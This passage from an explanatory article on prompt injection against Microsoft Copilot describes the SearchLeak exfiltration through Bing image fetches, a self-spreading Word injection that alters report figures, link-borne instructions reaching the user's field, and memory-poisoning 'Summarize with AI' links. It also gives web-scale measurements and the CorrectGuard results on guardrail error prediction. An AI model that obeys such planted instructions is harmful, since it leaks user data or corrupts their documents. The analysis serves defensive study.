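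Copilot disarmed images in its answers only after an answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of approved sites and would fetch an outside address. Bing was also on the approved list that Ravia published in 2025. That year, Microsoft wrote that it responds to a reported flaw by protecting against the whole class, including variants. Microsoft apparently missed this flaw in its review after EchoLeak, unless Bing became exploitable later.

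According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Varonis had already used the same entry point against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it reported in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed that flaw in January 2026. Microsoft has since fixed SearchLeak too, and says it has no evidence of malicious use.

The Word case differs from both because no data has to leave the company. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a blog post by Håkon Måløy, gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis with hidden instructions in it. When the employee uses it as a source for a financial report, Copilot changes the report's figures and copies the hidden instructions into it. The same thing happens when a colleague uses that report as a source for another one, even if the original analysis is gone. Greshake and colleagues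 warned of such worms in 2023.

Microsoft's advice to exempt trusted sources from the document check would be risky here. In Måløy's example, the second carrier is an internal report written by a colleague, the kind of source a company would exempt. Blocking outgoing requests would not help, because the damage is in a document the user asked Copilot to write.

Måløy reported the problem on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. The first fix, a new editing feature, went live on 3 April and stopped the attack as he had originally worded it. On 9 April he made the attack work again by giving Copilot a different malicious task. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5, and a day later the attack worked on the newer GPT-5.6.

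Måløy published after 144 days, while the attack still worked, but withheld the prompts. Other researchers therefore cannot easily check his account of the two repairs or test a detector on his documents. He advises users to review the documents they give Copilot and the ones it produces.

### An outsider's instruction in the user's field

SearchLeak tests Microsoft's division between user prompts and documents because an outsider's instruction reached Copilot as if the user had typed it. Varonis does not say whether an injection detector read the query, so the consequences for detection are inferred from how Prompt Shields works.

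An application that treats the query as the user's prompt would naturally put it in the `userPrompt` field. But a plain instruction to find an email and pass on its subject line belongs to the information-gathering class, which only the document check covers. The user check could therefore miss the attack even when working as designed.

Putting the query in the document field would apply the right check, but it might cause many false alarms, because any query to an assistant is a command and people save and share links to searches for good reasons. A detector that sees only the text cannot distinguish a search that Bob bookmarked from the same search in a link from Eve.

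The application can detect that the query came from a link and not from the keyboard, so it could put the query in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter. This would stop the attack from running on a single click, although some users would press Enter without reading the query, just as some people paste prompts from strangers.

Microsoft classifies such attacks by who wrote the instruction. In a post on detecting prompt abuse, it imagines a finance analyst who asks an AI tool to summarise a news article. The link ends with a hidden instruction to describe the article negatively, and the tool adds the whole link to the prompt. Microsoft calls this indirect prompt injection because the analyst typed nothing unsafe. But a service that sorts text by input field would label it a user attack if the tool pasted the link into the user's message.

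A developer who relies on separate fields therefore has to trace each piece of text to its author, including text that the application inserts on the user's behalf. A shared link, a browser extension or a calendar invitation could put a stranger's words into the user's message.

### Injected instructions in email and on the web

Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites to influence visitors' AI assistants. The buttons' links also carry hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores such an instruction in its memory, the instruction can affect later conversations.

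Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The aim was promotion, but a biased recommendation about a medical or financial service could still do harm.

The count covers only attempts to promote something, so it does not show what share of injections in email are meant to steal data or cause damage. Each different prompt is counted once, whether it reached one inbox or thousands, and whether or not an assistant that received it followed it.

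In April 2026 Google reported on a much larger search of the open web. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, and filtered them in three steps:

1. A program looked for phrases common in injections, such as an order to ignore instructions.
2. Google's Gemini model judged the intent of the suspicious text and whether it belonged on the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

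Most matches from Google's simple search of the open web were harmless, because research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injections to discuss them. This suggests that harmless text containing the vocabulary of an attack may be more common on the open web than actual injections.

The genuine injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and instructions meant to keep AI agents off a site. Google also found a small number that tried to steal data and some that told an agent to delete the user's files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

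Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not publish the number of injections or the share that was malicious. The increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Some of it might also come from differences in snapshot size, since a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this.

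The search also left out most social media and anything behind a login, because Common Crawl doesn't include them. The first step finds only familiar phrases, so it would probably miss an injection worded like an ordinary instruction to a human reader, as the EchoLeak email was. The crude attacks that Google found may be typical of the web or just the easiest to find.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of Forcepoint, a security company. Both companies found harmless and malicious injections.

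*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed injections on thousands of pages and hosts, in all three of its data sources. Most came from a small set of templates, and the rest were many rare variants. A detector that learned only those templates could therefore catch most injections on the web, and a vendor who tested it on this kind of traffic might report a very high detection rate even if it missed most of the rare variants. Those misses matter because an attacker who targets one company has good reason to write a new variant.

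### What gets published and what does not

Three successful attacks on Copilot do not show how often its defences fail, because researchers seldom write up blocked attempts and companies seldom publish the attacks their detectors stop. Copilot's detector might have stopped thousands of emails for every one that got through, or very few.

Attacks that get past a detector are also less likely to be published if they do no harm. Neither Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability nor Google's bug bounty programme covers such harmless bypasses, so a researcher has little to report if the model doesn't follow the instructions in a malicious email or if permissions block the resulting action. Published cases are therefore mostly ones in which every layer failed. They make whole applications look less secure than they are and leave out many of the detector's misses.

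Microsoft says indirect prompt injection is one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that people report to it. These reports reflect what researchers choose to study and what Microsoft accepts as a vulnerability, and criminals may prefer other techniques.

Criminals who succeed have no reason to publish their methods, and their victims may not notice the attack. In EchoLeak, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft warns that attempts to get at sensitive information can go unnoticed if an organisation does not log how people use its AI tools. A lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that there are none, especially where nobody kept the records needed to find them.

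Direct jailbreaks are unlikely to produce security advisories like those for EchoLeak and SearchLeak. A user who gets a chatbot to swear may post the result, as DPD's customers did, but a user who obtains something dangerous will probably keep quiet. Counts of published incidents therefore cannot show whether detectors miss direct jailbreaks or indirect prompt injections more often.

### Why operators seldom know the error rates

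A company that runs a detector can see far more than the public, but it still has trouble measuring the detector's accuracy. Attacks the detector misses raise no alert, so someone has to look for them among the texts that passed.

That search is slow because attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a million documents with ten injections, the detector misses four. A reviewer who read the unflagged documents in random order would go through about 200,000, on average, before finding the first miss.

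False alarms are easier to count than missed attacks because the detector has already flagged them. Customers of Prompt Shields can view its alerts in Defender, Microsoft's security monitoring product, alongside other signs of an attack. But someone has to read each flagged text and decide whether it was an attack. Anthropic's published refusal rates do not separate false alarms from real attacks.

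An operator can also send known attacks through the live system. This is a good way to find a missing delimiter or an unsupported tool, but it measures detection only on those attacks.

Privacy rules can prevent even a small review. *CorrectGuard*, an October 2026 paper by three Microsoft researchers, describes services that promise customers not to keep their data or let staff read it. Such a service can record that a detector flagged a text, but nobody is allowed to read the text to check the decision. In stricter settings, even another model is not allowed to read it. Commercial detectors often return only a yes-or-no verdict, so the operator also cannot tell which decisions were close.

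### Predicting a detector's mistakes

The Microsoft researchers tried to solve this problem with a second model that predicts whether a detector's decision is correct. If *x* is the text, *ŷ* is the detector's decision and *y* is the right answer, the second model estimates

*c*(*x*, *ŷ*) = P(*y* = *ŷ* | *x*, *ŷ*).

The model learns from public examples with known answers and could then judge decisions on private text without anyone reading it. To simulate the move from public to private text, the researchers trained or prompted the model with examples from 12 of 13 public datasets and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this until they had tested it on every dataset.

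They tested three open-weight guardrails, which anyone can download, instead of Prompt Shields or any other commercial detector. The second column of figures below shows how often a guardrail flagged harmless text. The last two columns show how often the second model was right about the guardrail's decisions, first when that model was GPT-5.4 reading the text and then when it was a small model that received only a privacy-preserving fingerprint.

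| Guardrail | Attacks and harmful texts missed | False alarm rate | Guardrail's accuracy | Second model's accuracy, GPT-5.4 | Second model's accuracy, fingerprint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Granite Guardian | 59% | 10% | 58% | 82–84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 46% | 7% | 68% | 76–79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 49% | 6% | 69% | 81–83% | 72% |

On average, the guardrails missed about half of the texts they should have flagged. The averages give every dataset equal weight, whether it has 400 texts or 6,000. One dataset contains only harmless text, so it cannot count towards the miss rate. The datasets also mix requests for harmful content with jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract information. The miss rates therefore do not estimate how many injections a specialised detector would miss in a real inbox.

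The second model has to beat the simple rule of assuming that the guardrail is always right, which is correct exactly as often as the guardrail is. GPT-5.4 beat this rule by 24 to 26 percentage points for Granite Guardian, the weakest guardrail, but by only 9 to 11 points for Qwen3Guard. For Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 beat the rule in only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on the prompt. It found about 60% of Qwen3Guard's mistakes, and only a little over half of the decisions it flagged as mistakes were actually wrong.

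Even with Granite Guardian, the two versions of GPT-5.4 that helped on most datasets did not help on the emails from Microsoft's injection contest. Those emails are probably the closest of the 13 datasets to what an attacker would send to an assistant like Copilot.

The predicted probabilities were too unreliable to average into an estimate of a detector's overall accuracy. GPT-5.4 gave no probabilities in this experiment, and for the models that did, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was at least 20 percentage points. *CorrectGuard* therefore recommends using the predictions to rank decisions, so that the operator can accept those most likely to be correct and send the rest to a stronger model. If the operator tolerates errors in 10% of the accepted decisions, the best rankings let it accept between 24% and 36% of all decisions.

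GPT-5.4 is a much more capable model than the guardrails, so it may have succeeded simply because it is better at recognising attacks. An operator who is allowed to send every text to GPT-5.4 could use it as the detector, if the cost and delay were acceptable.

Where the rules forbid any model from reading the text, the operator has only the text's fingerprint. Software makes the fingerprint by removing personal details, turning the text into a list of numbers, keeping only each number's sign, and adding random noise. The small model that used these fingerprints found between 14% and 29% of the guardrails' mistakes. For Qwen3Guard, the model was slightly less accurate than always trusting the guardrail.
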